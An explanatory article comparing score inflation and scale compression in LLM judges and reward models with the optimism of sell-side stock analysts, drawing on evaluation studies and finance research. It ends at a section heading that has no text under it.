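# Rating inflation in AI judges and reward models, compared with the optimism of stock analysts

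## Stock analysts, LLM judges and reward models as raters

Rating inflation is a rater's tendency to give higher scores than the work deserves. Economists have studied it for decades in sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokerages, publish ratings of companies for investors, and seldom recommend selling. Researchers now suspect that some AI raters also inflate their scores. Developers use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to grade the work of other models. They also train separate scoring models, called reward models, whose scores guide a chatbot's training. Do these AI raters inflate their scores as analysts do, and would the remedies that regulators and brokerages have tried on analysts work on them?

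An analyst has a salary, a career and clients that an unwelcome rating can put at risk, but a model that grades has none of these. Its scores come from its training and its prompt, so an explanation of analysts' optimism based on bonuses or fear of an angry chief executive cannot be applied to models unchanged. The people who choose the model and write the prompt do have interests, though. A company that grades its own product with a judge it chose gains from a generous judge, much as a bank gains when its analyst rates a client favorably.

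### Analysts and their ratings

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor guide *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, sell-side analysts typically work for brokerages, many of which also run an investment bank. Buy-side analysts work for money managers, such as mutual funds and hedge funds, and advise only their own employer. Independent analysts work for firms that do not usually bring the rated companies' shares to market, and often sell their reports by subscription. Sell-side analysts publish the most widely and have been accused of optimism.

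A sell-side analyst usually follows the companies of one industry, reports on each and gives it a rating. In the simplest scheme, "buy" means that the analyst expects the shares to do well enough to be worth buying, "hold" that an owner should keep them but has no strong reason to buy more, and "sell" that an owner should sell them. Many firms use other words, such as "outperform", "accumulate", "neutral" or "underweight", and some use five grades. Ratings can also be relative. An analyst who rates a share "underweight" expects it to do worse than the average share in the same coverage group, though its price may still rise. Because meanings differ between firms, the SEC tells investors to read each firm's definitions. In March 2026, 58.2% of all ratings on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were buy ratings and 5.3% were sell ratings, according to FactSet's *Earnings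 Insight* (2026).

Fund managers read analysts' reports as one source among several. Private investors may hear only the rating, on television or online, and a mention by a popular analyst can move a share price for a while even when nothing about the company has changed. Executives at the rated companies read the reports too, and can stop returning calls from an analyst who criticizes the company.

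Most of these readers don't pay for reports directly. Brokerages earn a commission on each trade, and favourable reports tend to bring in more trades. In 2002 Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported that commissions and other fees from investors did not cover the cost of research, and that investment banking heavily subsidised it. Investment banks help companies raise money, above all by underwriting, which means organising the sale of a company's new shares. The companies that pay for this work are the same ones the bank's analysts rate. An analyst whose bank underwrote a company's shares is therefore an affiliated rater, one with a tie to the rated party. American rules from 2002 forbid firms from tying an analyst's pay to particular banking deals, but the wider business relationship remains. Brokerages also have a reason not to be too optimistic, because their reputation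 suffers if clients keep losing money on their advice.

The cost of research is more visible to European fund managers. According to S&P Global's *Joint Payments and the Future of Research Funding* (2026), managers in the UK and the EU can pay for research themselves or charge it to their clients, and many are now considering joint payments, in which one commission covers both the trade and the research. The EU's new rules on such payments apply from 6 June 2026, according to *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Under any of these arrangements, the person who most needs an accurate rating has little direct say over the analyst who writes it.

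### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare pieces of work. The evaluator gives the model the work and instructions in ordinary language, and a program extracts the verdict from its reply. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4, then the strongest judge, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another.

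In pointwise rating the judge scores one item alone. A prompt for it, shortened and reworded from theirs, could run:

> Assess how helpful, accurate and detailed this answer is. Explain your view in a few sentences, then give a score from 1 to 10.

In pairwise rating the judge chooses the better of two:

> Here are two answers to one question. Decide which is better, whatever their order or length, and finish with A, B or "tie".

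Pairwise rating needs many more comparisons as the number of systems grows, with 45 pairs for ten systems and 4,950 for a hundred. The order of the answers can also sway the verdict, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice with the positions swapped and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. But Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and probably shift more when the judge model changes. Pointwise rating needs no second answer, and Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe it as often the more practical format and the more widely adopted one. The choice of format matters a good deal for inflation because a judge that only names the better of two answers may name the wrong one but cannot rate both too high.

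Most leaderboards, the public tables that rank models, depend on LLM judges, according to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026). Developers also use judges to compare variants of a model, choose which to promote towards release, and filter generated text. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes some of these uses. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) adds content moderation, the production of preference data for training, and revision loops in which a judge's score determines whether a draft is revised again.

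Whoever chooses the model and writes the prompt also sets the level of the scores, knowingly or not. Li and colleagues took up their subject after seeing this happen while grading a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt, the scores of unrelated answers changed. Changing the model can have a larger effect. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models re-judge 4,000 pairs of answers that users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, had already voted on. They then ranked the nine systems behind the answers, once by the human votes and once by each judge. The judges' rankings scored between 0.17 and 0.89 on a measure where 1 means the same order as the human ranking and 0 means no relation to it.

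The comparison covers only nine systems, so the gap between 0.67, the figure for two of the judges, and 0.89 comes down to four of the 36 pairs of systems. The lowest figure, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, is harder to attribute to chance. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 of the 23 pairs that human voters had clearly separated, and agreed with the voters on only seven of those 14. This doesn't prove that any judge was wrong about quality, since Arena voters have their own tastes, but a developer could try several judges and publish the most flattering result without improving any answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats the same ambiguity as a problem of validity, because a reader who sees a score rise cannot tell whether the model improved or the judge changed.

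### Reward models

A reward model also gives an answer a numerical score. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that reward models usually give no explanation with the score and that their criteria depend on their training data, whereas an LLM judge receives its criteria in the prompt.

To train a reward model, developers collect many questions with two answers each and ask human raters, or in some cases an LLM judge, which answer they prefer. They then take a pretrained language model, add a small component that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, in which the gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means a chance of about 88% that the rater would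 prefer the higher-scoring answer. Because the raters only compare answers and don't rate each one by itself, the scores have no natural zero. Scores of 7 and 5 fit a recorded preference exactly as well as scores of 2 and 0.

The reward model then stands in for the human raters. The policy, which is the model in training, writes answers to many questions. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The two stages together are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, as in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An investor who distrusts an analyst can mentally lower every rating by a grade, but the training algorithm uses the reward model's scores without any such correction unless its designers build one in.

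### When a high score does harm

A rater is lenient when its scores are above a stated reference on average, and severe when they are below it. Scale compression is a separate fault, in which scores differ by less than they should given the differences in quality. Suppose trusted human graders give three essays 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. A judge that gives them 6, 8 and 10 is lenient by two points but keeps the gaps between them. A judge that gives them 5, 6 and 7 gets the average right but halves the gaps. Scores of 8, 8.5 and 9 show both faults. Rating inflation means leniency, whether or not the scores also crowd together near the top. Scores can crowd together elsewhere on the scale without leniency, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM raters drifted towards the middle and avoided extreme scores.

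Leniency does harm when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold. If the pass mark for the three essays is 7, the human graders pass one and the judge that adds two points passes two. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten models on a pass-or-fail task. They gave the models 600 answers to very hard exam questions, along with the correct solutions, and had them mark each answer correct or incorrect. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of their errors that were false passes varied with the prompt, from 81.3% with a short prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. An average judge made about 21 errors in 600, so it passed roughly 17 wrong answers with the short prompt and roughly 11 with the long one.

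The choice of model mattered even more. On 124 answers where nearly all the judge set-ups agreed, every error by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a false fail and every error by Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass. The share of errors in each direction is a narrower measure than an average score above a reference. The judges' majority vote also determined most of the correct verdicts, so a mistake most of them shared would not show up. Still, the two models had similar accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference in their errors.

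An investor deciding whether to own one company's shares also depends on the rating's level. The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. As late as November, virtually none of the analysts covering it were urging investors to sell, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity*. Enron had misstated its accounts, so some of those analysts may have been deceived rather than generous, but investors who took a "buy" rating literally lost their money either way.

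When developers have a model write several answers to one question and keep the one with the top score, the choice depends on the order of the answers and not on the absolute level of their scores, as Landesberg (2026) points out in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The judge that gives the essays 6, 8 and 10 puts the same one first as the human graders do, so the level of its scores would not affect the choice. An investor choosing one share within an industry could likewise use an analyst who rates the whole industry a grade too high, provided the order is right.

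Compression does more harm here. Landesberg imagines four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice between them is random, the expected quality is about 0.74, and the user misses the best answer three times out of four. Something similar happened in a test on 5,000 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5, scoring on a scale from 0 to 100, used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs that Landesberg compared. Choosing answers by its scores achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved.

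The model could often tell apart two answers to which it had given the same score, so much of the missing information was recoverable. When Landesberg had the same model compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the captured share of the possible improvement rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which raised the overall figures, but both methods used the same pairs.

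Leniency can also create ties, because a scale has a maximum score. A judge that adds two points to everything on a ten-point scale has to give 10 to essays worth 8, 9 and 10. The extra points don't affect a choice among middling essays, but they hide which of the good ones is best.

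## How to tell leniency, scale compression and poor ranking apart

One equation covers all three faults:

> score = a + b × quality + error

Suppose a judge's score equals *a* + *b* × quality + error, where quality is the score the work deserves on the same scale, and the error differs from item to item and averages zero. A perfect judge has *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and no errors. When *b* is 1, the judge is lenient if *a* is positive and severe if *a* is negative. When *b* is below 1, the scores are compressed. With *b* at 0.3, for example, an answer that is two points better scores only 0.6 of a point higher. Poor ranking comes from large errors, which put items in the wrong order.

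When b differs from 1, leniency depends on the average quality of the batch as well as on a. The average score exceeds the average quality by a − (1 − b) × average quality. For example, a judge with a = 2.5 and b = 0.5 is lenient by one point on a batch whose average quality is 3, but is not lenient on a batch whose average quality is 5.

### Five answers and four judges

Suppose five answers deserve 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the pass mark is 7, so two should pass. Judge A adds two points to every score, up to the maximum of 10. Judge B gives 6 + 0.3 × quality, rounded to a whole number. Judge C makes errors of one or two points but doesn't shift or compress the scores. Judge D gives 2.5 + 0.5 × quality. The slope in the table is b for the straight line that best fits each judge's scores.

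| | True quality | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Answer 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Answer 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Answer 5 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Number that pass | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation with quality | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1 |

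Judge A passes three answers, and a developer who knew about the extra two points could fix this by raising the pass mark to 9. Judge B passes four, and changing the pass mark can't fix that. It gives 8 to both the answer worth 5 and the answer worth 7, so three answers pass at a mark of 8 and only one at 9. Judge C passes the right number of answers, but one of them is the answer worth 5, which should fail.

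B and D both compress the scale. A compressing judge gives the correct score at only one level of quality, a / (1 − b). It overrates work below that level and underrates work above it. For B the level is about 8.6, so its scores cluster near the top and it overrates nearly all the work. For D the level is 5, so it overrates weak work and underrates strong work, but its average is exactly right. With a pass mark of 7, D fails an answer that should pass, while with a pass mark of 3 it would pass the worst of the five answers.

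An average error near zero is weak evidence that a judge uses the scale well. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), which compared 18 models as essay graders, Kimi-K2.6 scored only 0.01 points below the human raters on average but compressed the scale, as did all the other models. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared judges with workers who had rated AI-written answers to tasks from their own occupations. The open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.12 points above the workers on a nine-point scale, but its scores were bunched near the pass mark of 7, which meant just usable without edits. It accepted 78.4% of the answers, while the workers accepted 61.1%.

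### What a correlation leaves out

Evaluators often validate a judge by correlating its scores with human scores. The calculation subtracts each rater's average, which removes any constant the judge adds, and divides by that rater's spread, which removes any stretching or squeezing of the whole set of scores. A rank correlation ignores both as well, because it uses only the order of the scores. In the table, D has a perfect correlation and A and B come close. C has the lowest correlation, even though it is the only judge with both the right average and the right number of passes.

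Compression can still lower a correlation indirectly, by creating ties or by shrinking the real differences between scores while the errors stay the same size. You can't tell from the lower correlation which of these happened.

Adjusting a judge's scores can reduce its error without improving its ranking. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 ways of adjusting judges' scores to match human ones, and 14 significantly reduced the judges' error. The median rank correlation with the human scores was 0.494 both before and after the adjustment. This was inevitable for methods that never reorder items, but it was also true for the methods that could have reordered them.

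Choosing a judge by how well it ranks answers therefore does little to control how high its scores are. Two of Lyu and Thompson's judges ranked pairs of answers almost equally well, with accuracies of 0.595 and 0.596, but their average scores differed by 4.4 points. Lyu and Thompson also selected judges on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. When they selected by accuracy on pairs, the chosen judge misstated the share of acceptable answers by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Selecting by how accurately a judge estimated that share cut the error to 5.8 points and barely reduced accuracy on pairs. Selecting by average error alone was worse than either method because it always chose GPT-OSS-120B.

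The slope can also be too steep. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of programs, each made up of a raw version and one that a model had cleaned up. The judge's and the human's rankings correlated at 0.77, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. With only one human rater, we cannot tell which of them was wrong.

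To separate these faults, an evaluator needs the average gap, the slope and a measure of order. The spread of the scores is a poor substitute for the slope because errors widen the spread, so a judge that compresses real differences can still use the whole scale if its errors are large.

### Pass-or-fail judges

For a judge that only passes or fails work, sensitivity is the share of good items it passes, and specificity is the share of bad items it fails. A lenient judge has high sensitivity and low specificity. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found this pattern in models that checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

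If 900 of 1,000 items are good, a judge that passes 96% of good items and fails 25% of bad ones will pass 864 of the good items and fail 25 of the 100 bad ones, so it will be right 88.9% of the time. A judge that passed everything would be right 90% of the time. If only 500 of the items were good, the first judge would be right 60.5% of the time.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe two judges that looked for violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The first judge missed 20 of the violations and the second missed 36. The second had the higher overall accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless responses. The researchers recommend using the average of sensitivity and specificity instead, which is 0.81 for the first judge and 0.75 for the second.

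Some evaluators use statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which subtract the agreement two raters would reach by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports cases in which judges agreed on most labels but had chance-corrected agreement near zero, because they gave almost everything the same label, such as "safe". However, Collot and colleagues point out that the correction can push measured agreement towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well.

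The score equation also describes the pass rate that such a judge reports:

> reported pass rate = false-pass rate + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true pass rate

The false-pass rate, the share of bad items that the judge passes, corresponds to a, and the bracketed term to b. For the judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, b is only 0.21. If a model's true pass rate rose from 50% to 90%, the pass rate measured by this judge would rise from 85.5% to 93.9%.

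A judge that leans towards leniency can still report too low a pass rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a judge that passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. It overstates the pass rate of any model whose true rate is below 75% and understates it above that. At a true rate of 90% it reports 84%, because there are few bad answers to pass by mistake and many good ones to fail.

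*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of language models for finance, found that two judges with similar accuracy erred in opposite directions, as in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test. DeepSeek agreed with a human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%, but when they disagreed with the human, DeepSeek tended to reject answers and Claude tended to accept them. Switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised the reported scores by four to fifteen points. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ask evaluators to publish the full counts of right and wrong passes and fails next to any single agreement figure, and to state how they treated ties and abstentions.

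### What can look like inflation

High scores may simply mean that the work is good. One way to check is to include items of known quality. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges rate, from 1 to 5, answers that a benchmark had established as right or wrong. The right answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When the judges also received the correct solution, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. These judges could therefore use the ends of the scale, and much of their apparent compression came from not having the correct solutions.

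The human scores used as a reference may also be biased. If the human graders are harsh, an accurate judge looks lenient beside them. Random disagreement among graders affects this comparison less because, as Lyu and Thompson note, it lowers correlations but does not shift the average gap between human and model scores. Human graders may also reward something other than quality. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the human scores correlated at 0.73 with essay length, while the models' scores had a median correlation of 0.42. A model that scores long, weak essays lower than the humans did may be severe, or it may just give less weight to length.

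Whether a judge seems to work can depend on which people its scores are compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks). One judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the news article, but hardly at all with which system had written the summary.

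The cause of this split is unknown, but the procedure may explain part of it, because only the experts had a second round in which they saw one another's scores. Narayanan doesn't claim that either panel was right. Both were consistent enough to pass the usual reliability checks, so someone with only one panel could not have discovered the split from those checks. Readers can therefore learn little from an agreement figure unless its publisher says which panel was used.

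When several ratings are reasonable for the same item, making each human choose only one can bias the comparison between human and model ratings, according to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, because people and models may resolve the ambiguity differently. A gap between two judges' score levels is also ambiguous. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that the judges may assess an item differently, or may assess it alike but translate the assessment into different numbers, and that the scores alone cannot show which. The researchers therefore also read the judges' explanations. After an upgrade within the Qwen family, the new judge listed more defects than the old one but took positive stances more often.

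Regression to the mean can look like compression. Suppose every essay in a batch deserves a 5, but a human grader gives half a 4 and half a 6 by chance. A judge that gives every essay a 5 is right, but an auditor who sorts the essays by the human score will conclude that the judge overrates the lower-scoring half by a point and underrates the higher-scoring half by a point. More generally, random errors in the human scores flatten the fitted slope. If true differences in quality make up 80% of the variance in the human scores and chance the rest, a judge with a true b of 1 will appear to have a b of 0.8. To avoid this error, the auditor can sort the essays by one grader's scores and measure the judge against a second, independent grader's, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did in an audit of essay grading.

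The ends of the scale distort slopes too. Judge A adds two points to every answer, but its fitted slope is 0.9 rather than 1, only because the best answer cannot score above ten. The same limit can mislead an audit for bias. If a confident tone adds two points to any essay, an essay worth 5 rises to 7, but one worth 9 can rise only to 10, and an auditor may conclude that the judge rewards confidence more in weak writers. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) argues that in audits of language models, floors, ceilings and rounding can make two influences appear to strengthen or weaken each other when their effects simply add. Economists face the same problem when they compare changes between two groups. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) calls the usual comparison problematic for outcomes with a limited range and recommends other models for them.

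An auditor can check for a ceiling effect by looking at cases away from the top of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports this check for its finding that judges gave lower scores when the prompt contained an earlier score. The drops were somewhat larger near the top, as a ceiling effect would predict. But scores also fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of model and task away from the top, and the average change was −0.23 points on a scale that ends at 5, so the ceiling alone could not explain the result.

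The score equation treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this assumption can distort estimates in ways that more data will not correct. *Rating the Raters* (2026) instead uses the Rasch model from educational testing, which estimates the odds that a rater chooses one category over the category below it. These odds rise with the quality of the work and fall with the rater's severity. Each step has its own threshold, so the steps need not be equal. The score equation is still good enough for spotting a two-point shift, but small differences in slope between judges may depend on the assumption of equal steps.

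### Applying the tests to stock ratings

FactSet's figure of 58.2% buy ratings in March 2026 doesn't show whether analysts were too lenient, just as an AI judge's average score doesn't show leniency without human scores to compare it with. The right percentage depends on what "buy" means. If it means a return of at least 10% over the next year, 58.2% would be too low in a year when 70% of stocks return that much and too high in a year when 30% do.

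If "buy" means that a share will beat the median share in its sector, at most half of the sector can qualify. An analyst who rates 58% of the whole sector a buy must then be wrong about some of those shares, although one who covers only part of the sector could be right about all of them. If the benchmark is instead the sector's average return, more than half of the shares can beat it when a few do very badly. FactSet's figure combines brokerages that use different definitions of "buy", so no single benchmark applies to it.

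Once researchers have chosen a benchmark, they can test the level of the ratings by the proportion of buys that beat it, and the order of the ratings by the gap in later returns between buys and sells. But returns are noisy. A sound company's shares may fall in a given year for reasons no analyst could have foreseen, so a weak correlation between ratings and returns does not prove that analysts rank badly. Averaging over many companies removes much of this noise, but not the effect of a rise or fall in the whole market, which moves nearly every share at once. Testing analysts' optimism against an absolute benchmark therefore requires ratings from many years as well as many companies.

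## How optimistic stock analysts are, and why

Analysts rated large American companies more favorably in 2026 than at almost any other time since 2010. On 4 September, FactSet counted 12,924 ratings on companies in the S&P 500, of which 59.2% were buys, 35.9% holds and 4.9% sells. The percentages were almost the same in June, when Butters (2026), in *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, found 59.4% buys, 35.7% holds and 4.9% sells among 12,840 ratings. The five-year average for buys was 55.8%, and the highest month-end figure since at least 2010 was 59.5%, in May 2026. Ratings were even more favorable in 2000, when 74% were buys and 2% were sells.

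A year earlier, Butters (2025) had counted 55.8% buys, so the share rose by more than three percentage points in twelve months. Profits at these companies grew by more than 25% a year in the first two quarters of 2026, so better prospects could explain the rise even if analysts have not become more lenient. Better prospects don't explain why sells are rare even in the sector analysts favor least. In June that sector was consumer staples, which includes food and household goods, and 43% of its ratings were buys and only 9% were sells.

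Analysts usually also publish a target, the price they expect a share to reach, typically within a year. In September the targets together implied that the S&P 500 would rise by 19.3% in 12 months. Ratings and targets don't always match. Energy companies had one of the highest percentages of buy ratings, 64%, but their targets implied a rise of only 6.0%, the smallest of any sector. Energy shares had gained 21.2% since the end of June, so prices had probably caught up with some targets before analysts revised their ratings. Technology companies had a similar percentage of buy ratings, 69%, but their targets implied a rise of 25.9%.

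### Analysts usually underestimate earnings

Analysts also forecast each company's earnings per share, meaning its profit divided by its number of shares, but these forecasts tend to be too low. By 8 May 2026, 89% of S&P 500 companies had reported first-quarter results. FactSet found that 84% of them had earned more than analysts' average forecast, 5% had matched it and 11% had earned less. The five-year average for companies beating the forecast is 78%. If forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, about half of companies would beat them. The share that did so was 87% in the second quarter of 2026 and 84% in the third, with over 88% of companies reporting, according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026).

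The size of the error varies much more than the share of companies that beat their forecasts, which was the same in the first and third quarters. First-quarter earnings came in 18.2% above forecasts in total, but one-off gains made up part of that. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported $5.11 a share against a forecast of $2.68, and its profit included a gain of $37.7 billion, mostly because its stakes in private companies had risen in value. An analyst who left that gain out of a forecast was not necessarily being cautious about Alphabet's business. Third-quarter earnings were only 2.7% above forecasts, the narrowest margin in about four years, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

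Analysts usually lower their forecasts as the quarter goes on, which is one reason companies beat them so often. The average cut was 2.2% over the past five years and 4.2% over the past 20. Companies encourage these cuts by publishing guidance, their own estimates of coming earnings. Over five years, an average of 58% of quarterly guidance was below the analysts' figure. Cuts can't be the whole explanation, because analysts raised their forecasts during the first two months of the second quarter of 2026 and 87% of companies still beat them.

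Executives have good reason to want a forecast they can beat. In the first quarter of 2026, share prices fell an average of 4.9% in the days around the announcement for companies that missed the forecast, and rose 1.1% for companies that beat it.

Analysts' forecasts of a company's annual earnings often start too high and end too low. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) documented this "walk-down", as Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) note in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* An analyst can therefore rate a company too favorably and forecast its earnings too low in the same week. General optimism about companies would explain the favorable ratings but not the low forecasts.

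### Reasons to inflate a rating on purpose

Economists divide the explanations into strategic and sincere ones. In strategic explanations, analysts publish higher ratings than they believe in because they gain from it. In sincere explanations, they believe their ratings but are too optimistic. In an earlier version of *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) argue that regulators' fines and rules separating research from banking are likely to work only if incentives cause the inflation. Sincere misjudgment could carry over to AI judges more easily than strategic inflation.

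The best-known strategic explanation is that analysts inflate ratings to protect their bank's investment banking business. A company that dislikes its rating can take its business to another bank, so the bank has a reason to press the analyst for a better one, and the analyst has a reason to agree if pay or promotion depends on the bank's profits. Michaely and Womack (1999) tested this on companies that had recently gone public, comparing buy ratings from analysts whose bank had underwritten the offering with buy ratings from other analysts. The shares that the underwriters' analysts recommended did worse, both when the ratings came out and in the following months. This counts against the idea that underwriters' analysts are more favorable because they know the company better, since better knowledge should have led to better recommendations.

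Researchers have found a similar gap in other samples. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that 69% of affiliated analysts' ratings were above the consensus (the average of recent ratings of the same company), compared with 54% of other analysts' ratings. In *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005) studied 6,337 non-financial companies between 1994 and 2000, including companies that had not recently sold shares. After allowing for differences between analysts, banks and companies, the researchers found that analysts gave more favorable ratings, relative to the consensus, when their bank already had a relationship with the company.

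Commissions on trades give analysts a reason to be favorable even at a firm with no investment bank. Anyone with money can act on a buy rating, but a sell rating is useful mainly to people who already own the shares. Others would have to borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, which many investors can't or won't do. Ljungqvist and colleagues found more favorable ratings at banks with larger brokerage businesses. Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) compared firms that earned their money from underwriting, commissions, both or research alone, and concluded that the optimism came from the wish to generate trades, not from underwriting. If they are right, removing bankers' influence would leave much of the inflation in place. Fund managers add to the pressure because they don't want analysts to downgrade shares they already hold.

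Rated companies can also pressure analysts directly. According to Malmendier and Shanthikumar, executives often phone analysts to complain about low ratings. If executives stop speaking to an analyst, the analyst loses information that clients want. This pressure can affect analysts at any kind of firm, but it differs between ratings and forecasts. Executives like high ratings because they may support the share price, but shortly before an earnings announcement they prefer low forecasts.

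Both accuracy and optimism can help an analyst's career. Hong and Kubik (2003) related analysts' forecasts to their later moves between brokerages. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a prestigious firm, but among analysts of similar accuracy, those who were more optimistic than the consensus also did better. For analysts who covered companies that their own firm had underwritten, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more. The study measured optimism in earnings forecasts, so its result seems to conflict with the low forecasts that help companies beat expectations. The walk-down may explain both, if analysts are optimistic early in the year and cautious near the announcement.

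Large investors can punish analysts for inflated ratings. Pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions vote each year in *Institutional Investor* magazine's poll of the best analysts, and a high place raises an analyst's pay. Many also ask their portfolio managers which brokerages' research was useful before deciding where to send their trades. Ljungqvist and colleagues expected this to make analysts more careful about companies that institutions own, and found that analysts did rate companies owned mainly by institutions more cautiously than others they covered. The effect was stronger where more institutions held large blocks of shares. Analysts also forecast earnings more accurately for companies owned mainly by institutions, and reacted faster, usually with a downgrade, after a severe fall in their share price.

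This comparison follows one analyst across several companies, so a cheerful temperament cannot explain the result. But institutions choose which shares to own, and the companies they prefer may differ from others in ways that were not covered by the statistical controls.

Studies that measure ratings against a consensus can show that affiliated analysts are more lenient than others, but not how lenient the whole profession is. If every analyst rated every company one grade too high, the consensus would also be one grade too high, and no analyst would appear lenient. So we can't tell from the 54% of unaffiliated ratings above the consensus whether the consensus itself was right.

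### Reasons to believe an inflated rating

Honest analysts can still produce inflated ratings as a group if they choose which companies to cover. Suppose five analysts study a company that deserves a 3 on a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy). Their honest opinions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average to the correct 3. The two with the lowest opinions decide that the company isn't worth their clients' time and publish nothing. The three published ratings average 4, which is one point too high.

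Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. The winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, so a careful bidder bids less to allow for this. Analysts could likewise lower their ratings a little for the companies that look best, since they have probably misjudged some of them. Ratings are inflated because analysts don't make this adjustment.

McNichols and O'Brien (1997) argued that self-selection of this kind accounts for at least part of the observed optimism. In their account, conflicts of interest contribute to this self-selection by influencing which companies analysts choose to cover. An analyst who expects trouble for publishing a sell rating can avoid it by covering a different company. Every published rating is then sincere, even though incentives have kept unfavorable ones from being published.

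Self-selection should matter least in the S&P 500, because analysts have less choice about covering the largest companies. A brokerage that follows American technology shares can hardly leave out Nvidia or Microsoft. Companies in the index have an average of about 26 ratings each, and analysts still issue twelve buys for every sell. This suggests other causes of optimism, although analysts can still choose an industry they think well of.

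Analysts can also be too optimistic without meaning to mislead anyone, because they trust executives too much. Executives are usually an analyst's best-informed source about a company, but they have every reason to describe it favorably. Some of the analysts who recommended Enron may have been misled this way.

Sincere optimism could also account for the gap between affiliated analysts and others. A bank that agrees to sell a company's shares presumably thinks well of the company, and its analysts may come to share that view. An analyst's enthusiasm could also lead the bank to seek the company's business. In both cases affiliated analysts would give higher ratings than others and believe them. The gap is therefore real evidence that affiliated analysts are more lenient, but weak evidence about their motives.

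### Two statements by the same analyst

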